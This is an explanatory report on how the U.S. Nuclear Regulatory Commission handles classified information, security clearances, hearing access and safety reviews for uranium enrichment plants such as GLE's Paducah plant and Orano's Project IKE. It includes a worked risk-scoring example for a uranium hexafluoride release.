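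Approval can remain provisional for a long time. GLE's classified computers in Wilmington were already running under an interim authorization when the NRC extended it to October 31, 2025. In a letter to the NRC, GLE then asked for another interim authorization and stated that it was still meeting the conditions. Interim approval lets a company work while its security arrangements are still being developed, but repeated extensions can make temporary approval the norm.

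### The security plan in the license application

A separate rule, 10 CFR § 70.22(m), makes this program part of the license application. Anyone who applies to operate an enrichment plant must describe in full how they will prevent theft, unauthorized viewing of classified equipment and disclosure of classified matter. The rule applies above one "effective kilogram" of special nuclear material. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a decimal. At 5 percent enrichment, one effective kilogram is 400 kilograms of uranium. GLE's Wilmington license allowed up to 2.6 million kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 8 percent, which is more than 16,000 effective kilograms, so no commercial plant could operate below the threshold.

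Once the NRC grants the license, the plans become binding. The NRC's *Materials License* for Wilmington, issued in September 2012, required GLE to follow 15 listed documents or sets of documents. Two were security plans for classified matter, and four more covered cyber security or classified computer networks. Some of these applied to an engineering office in Oak Ridge and a manufacturing support facility, because the secrets were not confined to the proposed plant.

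GLE and Orano both obtained permission to file part of this material after the rest of their applications.

| | GLE, Paducah | Orano, Project IKE |
|---|---|---|
| Plans filed later | Security plan for classified matter, cyber security plan, transportation plan for classified matter | Information systems security plan |
| Exemption requested | June 26, 2025 | May 14, 2026 |
| Exemption granted | July 23, 2025 | May 20, 2026 |
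| Application accepted for review | August 4, 2025 | May 21, 2026 |
| Deadline for the missing plans | March 1, 2026 | September 21, 2026 |
| Hearing notice published | March 6, 2026 | August 12, 2026 |

In *Request for Exemption to the Requirement to Submit the SPPP*, GLE's licensing manager, Knowles (2025), said the plant's detailed design was not complete enough to support the three plans. He promised to submit them about six months after the application, and no later than eight. He argued that the delay would not put the public in more danger, because the NRC would still have to approve the plans before issuing the license. He also argued that it would let the safety review start sooner and bring new American enrichment capacity into service earlier.

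To grant the request, the staff had to accept some version of this argument. Under § 70.17, an exemption must be lawful, must not endanger life, property or the common defense and security, and must otherwise be in the public interest. Orano's request had to meet the same requirements. The NRC's *Acceptance of Orano Enrichment USA LLC Special Nuclear Material License Application* records the staff's approval and the new deadline but does not repeat the staff's reasons.

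GLE's argument about the unfinished design is convincing, because a company cannot say which doors will need alarms until it knows where the doors will be. The history of the Wilmington license supports the argument. GLE applied for the license in June 2009, but the dates listed for its cyber security and network plans begin in June 2011, and GLE revised the network plans less than eight weeks before the NRC issued the license. One of its security plans for classified matter has 12 dates, from June 2009 to November 2011.

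Knowles's claim that an exemption would lead the staff to ask fewer questions is weaker. The staff may well have fewer questions about a more mature plan, but it also has less time to ask them. And the benefit of building a plant sooner could justify postponing almost any part of an application.

The exemptions changed only the filing dates, so both companies still had to protect any classified matter they already held. The NRC warned GLE that if it missed the deadline, the staff might extend the review or deny the application, and gave Orano a similar warning.

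The late filing changed the order of the review. The staff began examining GLE's application about seven months before the security plans were due, which left roughly nine months of the 16-month review for the plans. When the NRC published its hearing notice in March 2026, it expected to finish the environmental impact statement in September and the safety evaluation report in January 2027. The environmental statement was published by late October, according to Nuclear News' *GLE and Silex announce final EIS for Paducah enrichment facility* (2026). The NRC issued the license on November 30, before the original target for the safety report, so the late security plans evidently did not delay the license.

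Orano's original schedule was tighter. The staff planned to draft its safety report "with holes" between May and July 2026 and to send Orano its questions in the same months, with one formal round for each technical area. The information systems plan was due in September, after that round, and the staff wanted a nearly final draft of the report in October. This would have left only a few weeks to review the plan and resolve any problems. The later extension of the review to June 2027 allows more time.

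Opponents faced a similar problem. They had 60 days from August 12 to file objections to Orano's plant, and the information systems plan was not due until the fortieth day. Anyone who needed sensitive unclassified information or Safeguards Information to prepare an objection had to request it within the first ten days, a month before the plan was due. The NRC accepts late requests and objections for good cause, and the fact that a document did not exist at the deadline is a strong reason. But the opponent has to make that argument, even though the applicant caused the delay.

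### Changes, reports and inspections

Under § 95.19, the company needs approval before it changes the site's name, location, floor plan or security controls, and it must apply at least 30 days ahead. It can make minor changes without prior approval but must report them within 30 days. The NRC lists a new mailing address for classified documents as a change that needs prior approval, and the appointment of a new facility security officer as a minor one. Every five years, the company must submit a complete security plan or certify that the existing one is current.

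At a licensed plant, a change to the plan can also require a license amendment. Urenco requested one for its New Mexico plant in June 2025, according to an NRC list. The list gives the request's title and date but does not describe the change.

Physical changes can bring inspectors to the site more than once. When GLE asked the NRC to approve a revised security plan for its Wilmington facilities, it said that agency staff had walked through the area before construction started and that it expected inspectors from the NRC's regional office to check that the area was ready for use. A visit before construction lets the NRC object to a bad layout while it is still cheap to change, and a visit afterwards shows whether the company built what it had described.

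After a company and its site are cleared, the NRC inspects premises, records and procedures as often as it considers necessary. Part 95 sets no minimum frequency and describes the NRC's security reviews as "aperiodic". Irregular visits are harder to prepare for, but an outsider cannot tell from the regulation whether the NRC has inspected a site often enough.

Between visits, the NRC depends on what companies report. A company must report a suspected crime involving classified information, such as theft or deliberate disclosure, within one hour and confirm it in writing within 30 days. It records other losses, compromises and rule breaches in a written log and sends the NRC a copy every month.

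The distinction depends on whether illegality is suspected, not on how much damage the loss could do. If a Secret drawing disappears and nothing suggests a crime, Part 95 lets the company wait for the next monthly log. A government-wide regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, partly closes this gap by requiring a prompt report once a preliminary inquiry confirms a loss. It is the operating manual for all companies in the National Industrial Security Program.

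Under § 95.57(c), companies must also send the NRC a record of every decision to classify, downgrade or declassify a document, either one at a time or monthly. Unlike incident reports, these records increase with ordinary work, because engineers designing a classified machine routinely produce classified documents. USEC sought an exemption from the requirement in 2012, but the outcome is unconfirmed. The records would let the NRC notice a company that classifies far more, or far less, than others with similar technology.

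The NRC does not expect much disagreement over those decisions. Its paperwork estimate included no hours for companies to challenge a classification. Companies may agree with the classification guides, or they may see little benefit in a dispute with their regulator. Overclassification may also help a company protect its trade secrets.

### Closing a site and disposing of equipment

A facility clearance ends when the company no longer needs classified matter or when the NRC decides that continued access would harm national security. In the first case, the company can return its classified matter, transfer it to someone authorized to receive it, or destroy it. It then has 30 days to certify that it has no classified matter left. It must still protect the classified information its people know.

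Part 95 names burning and pulping as acceptable ways to destroy paper, but it gives no method for hardware, whose shape or material may reveal classified information. Companies therefore propose a method for each kind of item. In *Request for Approval of Disposal Method of Classified Matter*, Jenny (2019), GLE's facility security officer, sent eight disposal plans to both DOE's classification office and the NRC. GLE made another request in July 2021, and the NRC replied about nine weeks later with *Approval of Disposal for Certain Classified Materials* (2021).

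A criminal case from Oak Ridge shows why scrap needs this much attention. Roy Oakley, who worked for a contractor at DOE's closed gaseous diffusion plant there, tried to sell pieces of enrichment equipment to an undercover FBI agent he believed represented France. He pleaded guilty in 2009 and was sentenced to six years in prison. An insider may find it easier to take a part from equipment awaiting destruction than to copy a drawing kept in a safe. The Oak Ridge site operated under DOE's security rules rather than Part 95, but a private plant would have the same weakness.

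### Penalties and the missing record of breaches

The NRC can impose a fine of more than $300,000 per violation per day or seek a court order to stop the violation. Willful violations of most of Part 95 are crimes. The exceptions include § 95.17, which requires companies to report changes in foreign ownership, and § 95.19, which requires approval for changes to the security plan. A manager could therefore be prosecuted under Part 95 for deliberately concealing a loss of classified documents from the NRC, but not for deliberately moving a classified office without approval, though the NRC could still fine the company for the move.

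The NRC can also choose not to punish a violation. In a letter dated March 10, 2022, *Compliance with 32 Code of Federal Regulations Part 117*, the agency told GLE it would use its enforcement discretion for past failures to comply with the government-wide manual. The manual's rules had taken effect in August 2021, according to the letter. The NRC gave GLE 30 days to submit a compliance plan and 180 days to comply, with more time for individual requirements if the agency agreed.

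GLE sent its plan in April and revised it in June, and the NRC asked for more information in August, according to the agency's *Approval of Global Laser Enrichment Compliance Plan*. The NRC was lenient with a company adapting to a new rulebook, which was reasonable. That leniency is weak evidence of how the NRC would respond if a company lost a centrifuge drawing.

The best test of Part 95 would be a count of violations and fines at the plants in New Mexico and Ohio, with some measure of how serious the violations were. The NRC's paperwork estimate can't provide that count because it covers only the number of monthly logs, not the entries in them. It lists 48 logs a year, 12 from each of the four licensees that hold classified matter. Audits by the NRC's Inspector General, an independent office inside the agency, could show whether the staff follows up on the entries. Without violation counts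 or audit results, there is no sound basis for calling the system effective or ineffective.

The NRC has good reason to withhold some of this information, because a report of a security weakness, such as a door that does not lock, is useful to a thief until someone fixes it. In Orano's case, the agency published its letter accepting the application but withheld the enclosure with the staff's detailed observations because it contained security-related information. Inspection findings about classified matter can be even more sensitive, since they may reveal both a weakness and what it leaves unprotected.

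That reasoning does not apply to every number. The NRC could wait a year or two and then publish combined figures for all four licensees on how many losses they reported, how many involved Secret matter and how long the repairs took. With only four companies, it would have to keep the categories broad so that readers could not trace an incident to a particular plant. The figures would still show whether breaches were becoming more or less common, which the NRC can already see from the monthly logs.

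## Clearing people: employees, reviewers, judges and opponents

A facility clearance covers a company and its site. Each person who reads classified material also needs a personal clearance, which the NRC calls an access authorization. Section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act bars the agency from giving anyone Restricted Data until investigators have reported on the person's character, associations and loyalty. The NRC must then find that access would not endanger the common defense and security. The section also requires an investigation before the NRC hires anyone, but the agency can let a recruit start earlier if that is clearly consistent with the national interest.

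Two regulations put this into practice for both Restricted Data and National Security Information. 10 CFR Part 25 covers how people apply for and keep a clearance, and Part 10 covers what happens when the NRC doubts that someone should have one.

### What L and Q clearances open

According to the eCFR's *Access Authorization* (2026), an L clearance covers Confidential Restricted Data and most Secret and Confidential National Security Information. A Q clearance also covers Secret Restricted Data, intelligence information and cryptographic information. A person with an L clearance could therefore read the Confidential guide to the Louisiana Energy Services centrifuge, but would need a Q clearance to read the SILEX guide, which is Secret Restricted Data.

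The NRC once proposed to let people with an L clearance see most Secret Restricted Data, but dropped the idea in its 1999 final rule, *NRC Federal Register Notice of Changes 3*. The change would have made it much cheaper to clear people for a laser plant, because an L normally requires a less extensive investigation than a Q. An L requires a Tier 3 investigation, which consists mainly of records checks. A Q requires a Tier 5 investigation, which other agencies use for Top Secret clearances, and in which investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most of the government's background investigations, usually conducts these too.

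### From request to decision

An authorized person, usually an official of the licensee or its contractor, must sign a clearance request on the applicant's behalf, stating that the applicant needs access. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on matters such as past jobs, foreign contacts and debts, and supplies fingerprints. If another agency oversees security at the site, the request goes to that agency instead of the NRC.

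The fee is DCSA's price for the investigation plus 90.2 percent of that price for the NRC's own processing. DCSA has charged more than $5,000 for a standard Tier 5 investigation in recent years, which puts the total for a Q clearance above $9,500. An L clearance costs far less because DCSA charges only hundreds of dollars for a Tier 3 investigation.

After the investigation, the NRC decides whether granting the clearance would be clearly consistent with the national interest. It normally sends a favorable decision to the employer, not to the applicant. Before seeing anything classified, the new holder must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the United States and attend a security briefing. The employer must apply to renew a Q clearance every five years and an L clearance every ten. Changes that bear on eligibility, including a marriage, must be reported to the NRC promptly.

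Part 25 sets no deadline for the investigation or the decision. Tier 5 cases across the government took roughly eight months on average in 2024, but that figure is weak evidence of how quickly the NRC handles its share of the work.

Foreign-owned companies also face a citizenship problem. Executive Order 12968, one of the legal bases for Part 25, normally limits clearances to U.S. citizens. A French engineer who has spent years on Orano's centrifuge could not get a Q clearance through the ordinary process and, like Silex's staff in Australia, would have to rely on an intergovernmental agreement.

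### Doubts, refusals and appeals

Part 10 (eCFR, *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Restricted Data*, 2026) lists 13 kinds of unfavorable information, including espionage, false answers on the questionnaire, gross carelessness with secrets, drug use and criminal convictions. Officials are supposed to weigh everything they know about the person, good and bad, including how serious the conduct was and how long ago it happened. But once they have credible unfavorable information, they are to recommend refusal unless other evidence shows that the person is reliable.

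One item on the list covers anyone who has called, even in private, for actions that "may be inimical to the interest of the United States". An official who read those words broadly could apply them to opponents of a plant, such as a campaigner who wants to stop domestic enrichment.

In August 2026 the NRC issued a rule, *NRC Modernization*, that replaces the list in Part 10 with a short description of how officials should assess the whole person and a reference to Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the government's common guidelines for clearance decisions. Those guidelines focus more clearly than the list on violent or illegal acts against the government. They also name foreign influence and financial trouble as separate concerns, whereas the list covers them mainly under a general item on people who might be open to pressure.

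According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Federal Register notice, the rule was to take effect on October 26 unless the agency received significant adverse comments by September 10. Whether the rule took effect is unconfirmed, but it should make little practical difference because the NRC had already adopted the guidelines in an internal directive.

If an interview or further investigation does not settle the NRC's doubts about a person, the NRC sends the person a letter explaining them in as much detail as national security allows. The person can request the underlying documents within 20 days, and the NRC has 30 days to hand over those that are unclassified and do not identify a confidential source. The person then has 20 days to request a hearing and must answer each allegation under oath. The NRC treats any unanswered allegation as admitted.

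An examiner, who must be a lawyer, presides over the hearing, and another NRC lawyer prepares and presents the case. The person may hire a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, within limits. Part 10 also provides for a three-member appeal panel. Two members must come from outside the security field, so the panel can't consist entirely of people whose job is to prevent leaks.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), federal judges have generally refused to review the merits of a clearance decision, although they may hear a claim that an agency broke its own procedures. An agency can therefore deny someone a clearance based partly on evidence that neither that person nor an outside judge has examined.

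### Need to know

A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. Before they can see a particular document, Part 25 also requires whoever lawfully holds it to determine that they need that specific information for an authorized government function.

Suppose an NRC chemical engineer with a Q clearance is studying how GLE's plant would contain a leak of uranium hexafluoride. She asks for a Secret document on weaknesses in the protection of the lasers. Her clearance is high enough, but the holder should refuse because she can assess the leak without the document. If the leak might force guards to leave their posts, she would have grounds to ask for the pages on that point.

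The need-to-know requirement also covers unclassified information. In October 2003 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) sent a chart of its handling rules to the judges in a licensing case about the Catawba reactors in South Carolina. The chart listed need to know for every category, including Safeguards Information and a company's proprietary information, neither of which requires a security clearance.

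The need-to-know requirement limits the damage that one disloyal or careless person can do, but it depends heavily on the judgment of whoever has the document. Under Part 25, the person who will disclose the information during a classified visit to a plant, often a company employee, decides whether the visitor needs to know it. NRC inspectors are in a stronger position because they can arrive unannounced with their credentials, and the NRC office responsible for licensing normally certifies their need to know for planned visits. An expert working for the plant's opponents has no such standing and would probably need an order from the Licensing Board.

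### How the NRC gets cleared reviewers and judges

The NRC processes every employee for an L or Q clearance, so it does not have to assemble a cleared team each time an application arrives. This is probably the most important reason it can review secret designs at all. A fire specialist who usually works on ordinary reactors may already have a clearance when the agency needs help reviewing an enrichment plant, although a reviewer with an L would have to obtain a Q before reading Secret Restricted Data.

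Licensing Board judges are also NRC employees, some of them part-time, and the same clearance rules apply to them. They need clearances because their cases can include the classified parts of an application. In its March 2026 notice for GLE's plant, the NRC directed its staff to put the application and all its supplements before the Board as exhibits.

Some employees start work before their clearance comes through. They can review the public and sensitive unclassified parts of an application, but Part 25 bars them from all classified information until the NRC has cleared them at the right level. The regulation provides no interim clearance for individuals, although companies can receive one for their sites.

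The NRC can clear someone faster by accepting a clearance from another agency. If that clearance is active, at an equivalent level and based on an adequate investigation no more than five years old, the person only has to complete a security acknowledgment form. The NRC charges licensees and other outside applicants a flat $95. It may still refuse the clearance, or order a new investigation at full price. A Secret clearance from the Department of Defense normally rests on a Tier 3 investigation, so it would generally support an L clearance but not a Q.

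DOE is the most useful source of cleared specialists, because it also uses L and Q clearances and its national laboratories employ people who know enrichment technology. The NRC already accepts DOE's program for reinvestigating clearance holders. But relying heavily on DOE's specialists would weaken the separation between the agency that finances enrichment plants and the one that licenses them. For example, a laboratory expert who had helped develop a centrifuge would know it well but be poorly placed to judge it independently.

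The loss of experienced staff could increase that reliance. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports above-normal attrition at the NRC and a White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 that would cut nearly 200 full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". A new recruit may need a clearance and years of practice before replacing a senior centrifuge reviewer. These figures cover the whole agency and do not show how many enrichment reviewers have a Q clearance or are waiting for one.

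### What a local group would need

In its order for Orano's plant, the NRC applies the same access requirements to opponents, their lawyers and witnesses, the company's employees and its own staff. This is fair in principle, but the staff and the company's key managers normally have clearances before the case begins, while a local group may start looking for cleared people only when the hearing notice appears.

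To challenge a classified chapter on accidents in the centrifuge hall, a group in Oak Ridge would need at least one expert who could understand the chapter and, in most cases, a representative who could argue about it in a closed session. If the chapter contained Secret Restricted Data, both would need Q clearances. Two Q clearances would cost more than $19,000 at full price, not including any pay for people's time.

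Oak Ridge is an unusually good place to find cleared experts because DOE has a national laboratory and a weapons plant there. The NRC can extend a current employee's clearance to a new activity, but someone paid by DOE may hesitate to testify against a project that DOE supports. A retired engineer might be more willing but would probably have to apply for a clearance again. Clearances end when people leave the work that required them, and Part 25 allows a simple reinstatement only within 24 months and only for people still with the same employer.

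The group would also need someone to sign the clearance request. Part 25 expressly covers participants in hearings, but it does not specify who signs for an opponent. The Orano order only directs people to the Division of Fuel Cycle for information. Before processing a request, the NRC's security office may ask the licensing office for approval. If the licensing office refuses, the security office returns the papers and the fee, and the section on processing applications provides no appeal.

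The hearing rules give opponents some protection from an unhelpful official. Under 10 CFR § 2.905, a party can ask the Licensing Board or the Commission for an order granting access to classified information that it may need to prepare its case. The order takes effect for each person once they have the required clearance. The Commission can refuse if access would be inimical to the common defense and security. If another agency supplied the information, that agency can block its release in writing.

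To get such an order, the group has to explain why it needs a chapter it has not read, and a general wish to check the company's work would probably not be enough. The public version of the application may help, because a heading or a reference to a withheld calculation can show what the chapter covers. An expert who knows how centrifuges fail could then identify a specific question the public version leaves open.

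Finally, the group needs a cleared room. Section 95.35 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules requires a recipient of classified documents to have approved storage before anyone can send them. Reading the chapter at an existing cleared site would be easier, but the Orano order lets people process and reproduce classified information only at such a site, so the lawyer could not take notes back to the office and write the classified part of a brief there.

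The expert could never tell the group's uncleared members what the chapter contained, because the nondisclosure agreement continues after the case ends. The members would have to decide whether to continue, settle or withdraw based on advice the expert could not fully explain. Some groups may reasonably prefer to remain uncleared and free to speak.

It is unconfirmed whether any opponent has completed all these steps in an enrichment case. In the Claiborne and New Mexico cases, opponents concentrated on issues such as the need for the plant, its finances and the disposal of depleted uranium, which they could largely argue without seeing classified information such as rotor drawings.

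### The lighter route to Safeguards Information

Safeguards Information is easier to obtain, although the NRC still investigates each reader. Under the Orano order, a group had to apply within ten days of the notice and name everyone who would see the material. It also had to explain why a specific objection depended on the information and show that the group or its expert had the technical competence to use it. Each person had to submit fingerprints, pay $403 and complete the government's background form for non-sensitive jobs, which is shorter than the form for a clearance.

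NRC staff then had ten days to decide whether the group was likely to qualify as a party and had a need to know. If they refused on either ground, the group had five days to challenge the decision before an administrative judge. If the staff agreed, the agency's personnel office checked whether each person was trustworthy and let them correct or explain the records before a final refusal. Successful applicants could read the material at an approved site or store it themselves, though the NRC might first have to inspect their storage arrangements.

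At the time of the Catawba case, the NRC's general definition of need to know referred to the duties of a job or contract, so an opponent normally needed a special order to obtain this information. The current procedure recognizes that someone may need it to challenge a license, but the NRC warns that broad requests are unlikely to succeed and that its staff may remove parts of a document before releasing it.

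| | Sensitive unclassified information | Safeguards Information | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the requester must show | Why the public version is not enough | Need to know and technical competence | Need to know |
| Personal check | None listed | Fingerprints, criminal records and background check | L or Q investigation |
| Fee per person | None listed | $403 | Investigation price plus 90.2 percent; $95 if the NRC accepts another agency's clearance |
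| Where people may read it | As the NRC's conditions allow | Approved site or the reader's own storage | Cleared site only |
| Target in the Orano order | Documents ready by day 40 | Background check finished by day 190 | None |

The main weakness of the Safeguards Information route is its timetable. The Licensing Board must decide by day 140 which opponents and objections to admit, but the NRC has until day 190 to finish the background checks. A group whose only objection depends on Safeguards Information could still be waiting for its background checks when the Board rules on the other objections.

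The order allows such a group to file later, but the rest of the schedule is tight. If a judge granted access on day 190, the group's objections would be due by day 218 and the last written replies by day 250. The Board would then have 65 days, until day 315, to rule on whether the objections are admissible, hear the evidence and issue its decision. The order discourages routine extensions, but it also directs the Board not to sacrifice fairness for speed.

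The order sets no timetable for access to classified information and advises people to contact the NRC immediately. If a Q clearance took eight months, the average for Tier 5 cases in 2024, a person who applied on the day of the notice would receive it around day 240, a hundred days after the Board's ruling on admission. The NRC could shorten this gap by inviting likely opponents to apply for clearance when it accepts a license application for review. In Orano's case, that would have given them almost 12 more weeks.

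The NRC has adopted new procedures for contested hearings that it announces on or after December 3, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The agency abandoned a plan to limit representation by people who are not lawyers, so a small group may still be able to have one technically trained member both represent it and read secret documents for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *modernizing security requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would also change Part 95 and the handling of Safeguards Information.

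## How cleared staff review the safety of a secret design

Cleared NRC reviewers can read the whole application for an enrichment plant. They look for ways the plant could hurt someone and decide whether the company has done enough to prevent it. They don't check how well the plant's secret machines enrich uranium. The staff reviewed USEC's American Centrifuge Plant this way between August 2004 and September 2006. They later did the same for GLE's laser plant at Wilmington, although nobody had ever run the laser process at full scale.

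### The review of the American Centrifuge Plant

USEC filed its application on August 23, 2004, according to the *Safety Evaluation Report for the American Centrifuge Plant in Piketon, Ohio*, which records the NRC staff's review and findings. In October the NRC accepted the application and announced a hearing. The NRC accepts an application when it is complete enough to review, before deciding whether the plant is safe.

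The staff worked mainly from NUREG-1520, a 2002 manual that lists what an application should contain on each subject and what reviewers should accept. A company may propose a different method, but the staff must then decide whether that method is good enough. The manual covers several kinds of fuel plant, so reviewers adjust it to the hazards of each. The staff ranked the centrifuge plant as the least hazardous kind, below plants that make ordinary reactor fuel and well below those that make fuel containing plutonium.

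When something was missing or unconvincing, the staff sent USEC a formal request for additional information, and USEC answered and revised its application. The staff's final report cites 2006 versions of the application and the safety analysis summary, and an organization chart the staff used at the March 2007 hearing came from revision 17. Some of those revisions probably reflected the company's own changes to the plant, but the version the NRC approved was clearly different from the one it received in 2004.

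Reviewers read classified material in rooms approved for it. For the Wilmington plant, they examined some of the detailed safety documents during a visit to the company. USEC had not yet identified where it would keep classified matter at its new plant, other than the matter it held under DOE's authority. The NRC staff approved USEC's security plan but added a license condition barring the company from handling classified matter without the clearances that Part 95 requires.

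The staff published its report in September 2006, 25 months after the filing. The staff concluded that the plant would not pose an undue risk to workers or the public. It proposed license conditions where it found a design or procedure incomplete.

### The reviewers and the secrets they needed

In *NRC Staff Testimony Related to HTS-5* (Echols, Henson and colleagues, 2007), seventeen NRC employees described their part in the case. Sixteen had worked on the review, and the other was to supervise inspections of the plant. They included chemical, electrical, structural and fire protection engineers, a specialist in nuclear chain reactions and an engineering psychologist, who studied how operators would use the controls.

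All the reviewers worked for an agency that processes every employee for a clearance, but some must have needed more classified facts about the centrifuge than others. The last column of the table is an inference from the work each discipline does.

| Discipline | What the reviewers had to judge | Likely need for classified centrifuge facts |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality safety | Whether uranium could start an accidental chain reaction | High: enrichment and quantity of uranium in the cascade |
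| Chemical safety and accident analysis | What could leak, and how badly | High in the centrifuge halls, low where workers handle cylinders |
| Material control and accounting | Whether the company would notice missing uranium | High: flows and quantities inside the process |
| Electrical systems, controls and human factors | Whether equipment and operators would respond correctly | Moderate: how the machines run and shut down |
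| Structural engineering | Whether buildings would survive earthquakes and storms | Moderate: weight and mounting of the machines |
| Physical protection, transport security and protection of classified matter | Whether the company could stop theft and leaks | Moderate: which parts are secret, but rarely how they work |
| Radiation protection and fire safety | Whether routine exposures and fires would stay under control | Low |
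| Decommissioning funds, organization and management | Whether the company had the money, people and procedures | Low |

Several of the same people later reviewed the Wilmington plant. Christopher Tripp examined criticality safety in both cases, and Keith Everly examined the protection of classified matter. An agency that receives an enrichment application only every few years depends heavily on reviewers who remember what went wrong in the last review, since a new reviewer can't learn that from the manual.

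The NRC also hired outside specialists. Thirteen people signed the staff's answers to the Licensing Board's questions about Wilmington (NRC, 2012). Four worked for contractors, Southwest Research Institute and ICF International, and had helped review structures, storms, earthquakes and decommissioning costs. An expert can usually review these subjects without understanding the secret process. Two of the nine NRC employees who signed had not taken part in the original review and had to study the relevant chapters afterwards.

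### What the company has to prove

The applicant bears the burden of proof, so gaps in the evidence count against it, and the NRC can refuse a license without showing that the plant would be dangerous. The staff asks whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. This standard does not require certainty, and the staff may rely partly on the applicant's promises about work it has not yet done.

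Most of the proof comes from the integrated safety analysis, the company's systematic study of possible accidents. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for the General Electric-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment LLC* (2012) sets out the usual steps. The company divides the plant into sections, called nodes, and lists the hazards and accident scenarios in each. It estimates how severe and how likely each accident would be without safeguards, then adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The regulations call each safeguard an "item relied on for safety", which can be equipment, such as a valve, or something a worker must do. The company keeps the full analysis and sends the NRC a summary.

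The limits in 10 CFR 70.61 apply to single accidents. They are different for workers than for people outside the controlled area, which is the land where the company can restrict access.

| Severity | Worker | Person outside the controlled area | Required likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Radiation dose of 100 rem or more, or a chemical exposure that could endanger life | 25 rem or more, intake of 30 milligrams or more of soluble uranium, or a chemical exposure that could cause irreversible or other serious, long-lasting harm | Highly unlikely |
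| Intermediate | 25 rem or more, or a chemical exposure that could cause irreversible or other serious, long-lasting harm | 5 rem or more, or a chemical exposure that could cause mild, temporary effects | Unlikely |

A release to the environment also counts as intermediate if its concentration, averaged over 24 hours, exceeds 5,000 times the NRC's normal discharge limits. A company can meet the rule by making an accident less likely or less harmful.

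The regulation describes chemical harm only in words, so the company has to propose numbers. USEC chose the Emergency Response Planning Guidelines of the American Industrial Hygiene Association, which give concentrations for exposures of up to an hour. For hydrogen fluoride, the corrosive gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride meets moist air, the guidelines are 2 parts per million for mild effects, 20 for serious or irreversible harm and 50 for danger to life. Under the usual reading, an accident would therefore be a high-consequence event if it exposed a neighbor to more than 20 parts per million or a worker to more than 50.

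The company must also show that uranium will remain subcritical, meaning it cannot sustain a chain reaction, in normal operation and in any credible abnormal condition. USEC promised to follow the industry's double contingency principle, under which at least two unlikely and independent changes must happen together before an accidental chain reaction is possible.

The words "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" have no numerical definition in the regulation either. The company proposes one, and the staff decides whether to accept it. NUREG-1520 suggests that a highly unlikely accident should happen less than once in 100,000 years. It derives this figure from a goal of less than one serious accident per century across the industry, which allows about 1,000 accident sequences at that frequency. The figure therefore applies to each sequence, and a plant with 50 sequences at that frequency could expect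 a serious accident about once in 2,000 years.

### Scoring a release of uranium hexafluoride

The following illustrative example uses invented release and failure figures, but its setting comes from USEC's *License Application for the American Centrifuge Plant*. In one building, workers would heat a large cylinder until the uranium hexafluoride inside melted, take a sample and transfer the liquid to smaller cylinders for customers. While the material was liquid, the cylinders would stay inside autoclaves, sealed pressure vessels that can contain a leak.

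Suppose that a connecting pipe breaks and 250 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride escapes from the building. About 169 kilograms of that is uranium, which reacts with moisture in the air to form a soluble compound. A person who stood downwind for the whole release would inhale:

intake = uranium released × dilution factor × breathing rate

The dilution factor converts the amount released into the exposure at a particular place. For a point 670 meters away, roughly the distance from the plant to the nearest home, a value of 0.0007 seconds per cubic meter is reasonable on a still night. Such weather gives high exposures because the plume spreads slowly, and for that reason the staff assumed it at Wilmington. With a breathing rate of 0.00035 cubic meters per second, the intake is:

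169,000,000 mg × 0.0007 × 0.00035 ≈ 41 mg

That exceeds the limit of 30 milligrams, so the accident has high consequences, which NUREG-1520 scores as 3. The danger is chemical, because soluble uranium damages the kidneys. The same intake of uranium enriched to 5 percent would give a radiation dose of only about 0.2 rem.

The likelihood score uses powers of ten. An event expected about once in ten years scores −1, and a safeguard that fails about once in every thousand times it is needed scores −3. The analyst adds the scores for everything that must go wrong for the accident to happen. A total of −5 or lower is highly unlikely (category 1), a total above −5 but no higher than −4 is unlikely (category 2), and anything above −4 is not unlikely (category 3). The analyst then multiplies the likelihood category by the consequence score to get a risk index, which must be 4 or less.

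In this example, the pipe breaks once in ten years (−1), the autoclave fails to contain the leak once in a thousand times (−3), and a detector fails to trigger a shutoff valve once in a hundred times (−2).

| Safeguards counted | Likelihood total | Likelihood category | Risk index | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Autoclave | −4 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Autoclave and shutoff valve | −6 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

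The company would have to list both the autoclave and the shutoff system as items relied on for safety, then maintain and test them. The result also depends on the two safeguards being independent. If the autoclave's own vents closed only on a signal from the same detector, a single detector failure could disable both safeguards. The total for that route would then be −3, and the risk index would return to 9. Reviewers therefore need the wiring and piping diagrams as well as the scores.

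### How much of the risk outsiders can judge

This example does not depend on the design of a rotor, so anyone with the public application, the NRC's manual and some training could work through a similar accident and challenge the assumptions. The NRC expected to find liquid uranium hexafluoride in only one building at USEC's plant, the one where workers would melt it. In the centrifuges it is a gas below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak at first draws air in rather than pushing gas out.

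The NRC found that storing and transferring uranium hexafluoride at the Wilmington laser plant posed the same hazards as at centrifuge plants. It considered withdrawing enriched uranium and handling full cylinders a greater risk for accidental chain reactions than the laser process itself, and the nuclear industry already did both routinely.

One of the company's estimates shows how much of an accident sequence can be public. GLE considered an accident in which a forklift damages a cylinder of enriched uranium and enough rain follows to start a chain reaction. It estimated that this would happen about once in two million years, 20 times rarer than the manual's guideline for a highly unlikely event. An outsider can question every part of that estimate, from the strength of the cylinder to the local rainfall.

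The analysis of storms and floods is just as open to outside scrutiny. GLE designed the plant for hurricane winds of 157.5 miles per hour, and the staff agreed that even a tornado of 135 miles per hour was highly unlikely at the site. GLE estimated the highest likely storm surge on the open coast at 21.9 feet, and the plant was to stand 25 feet above sea level and more than ten miles inland.

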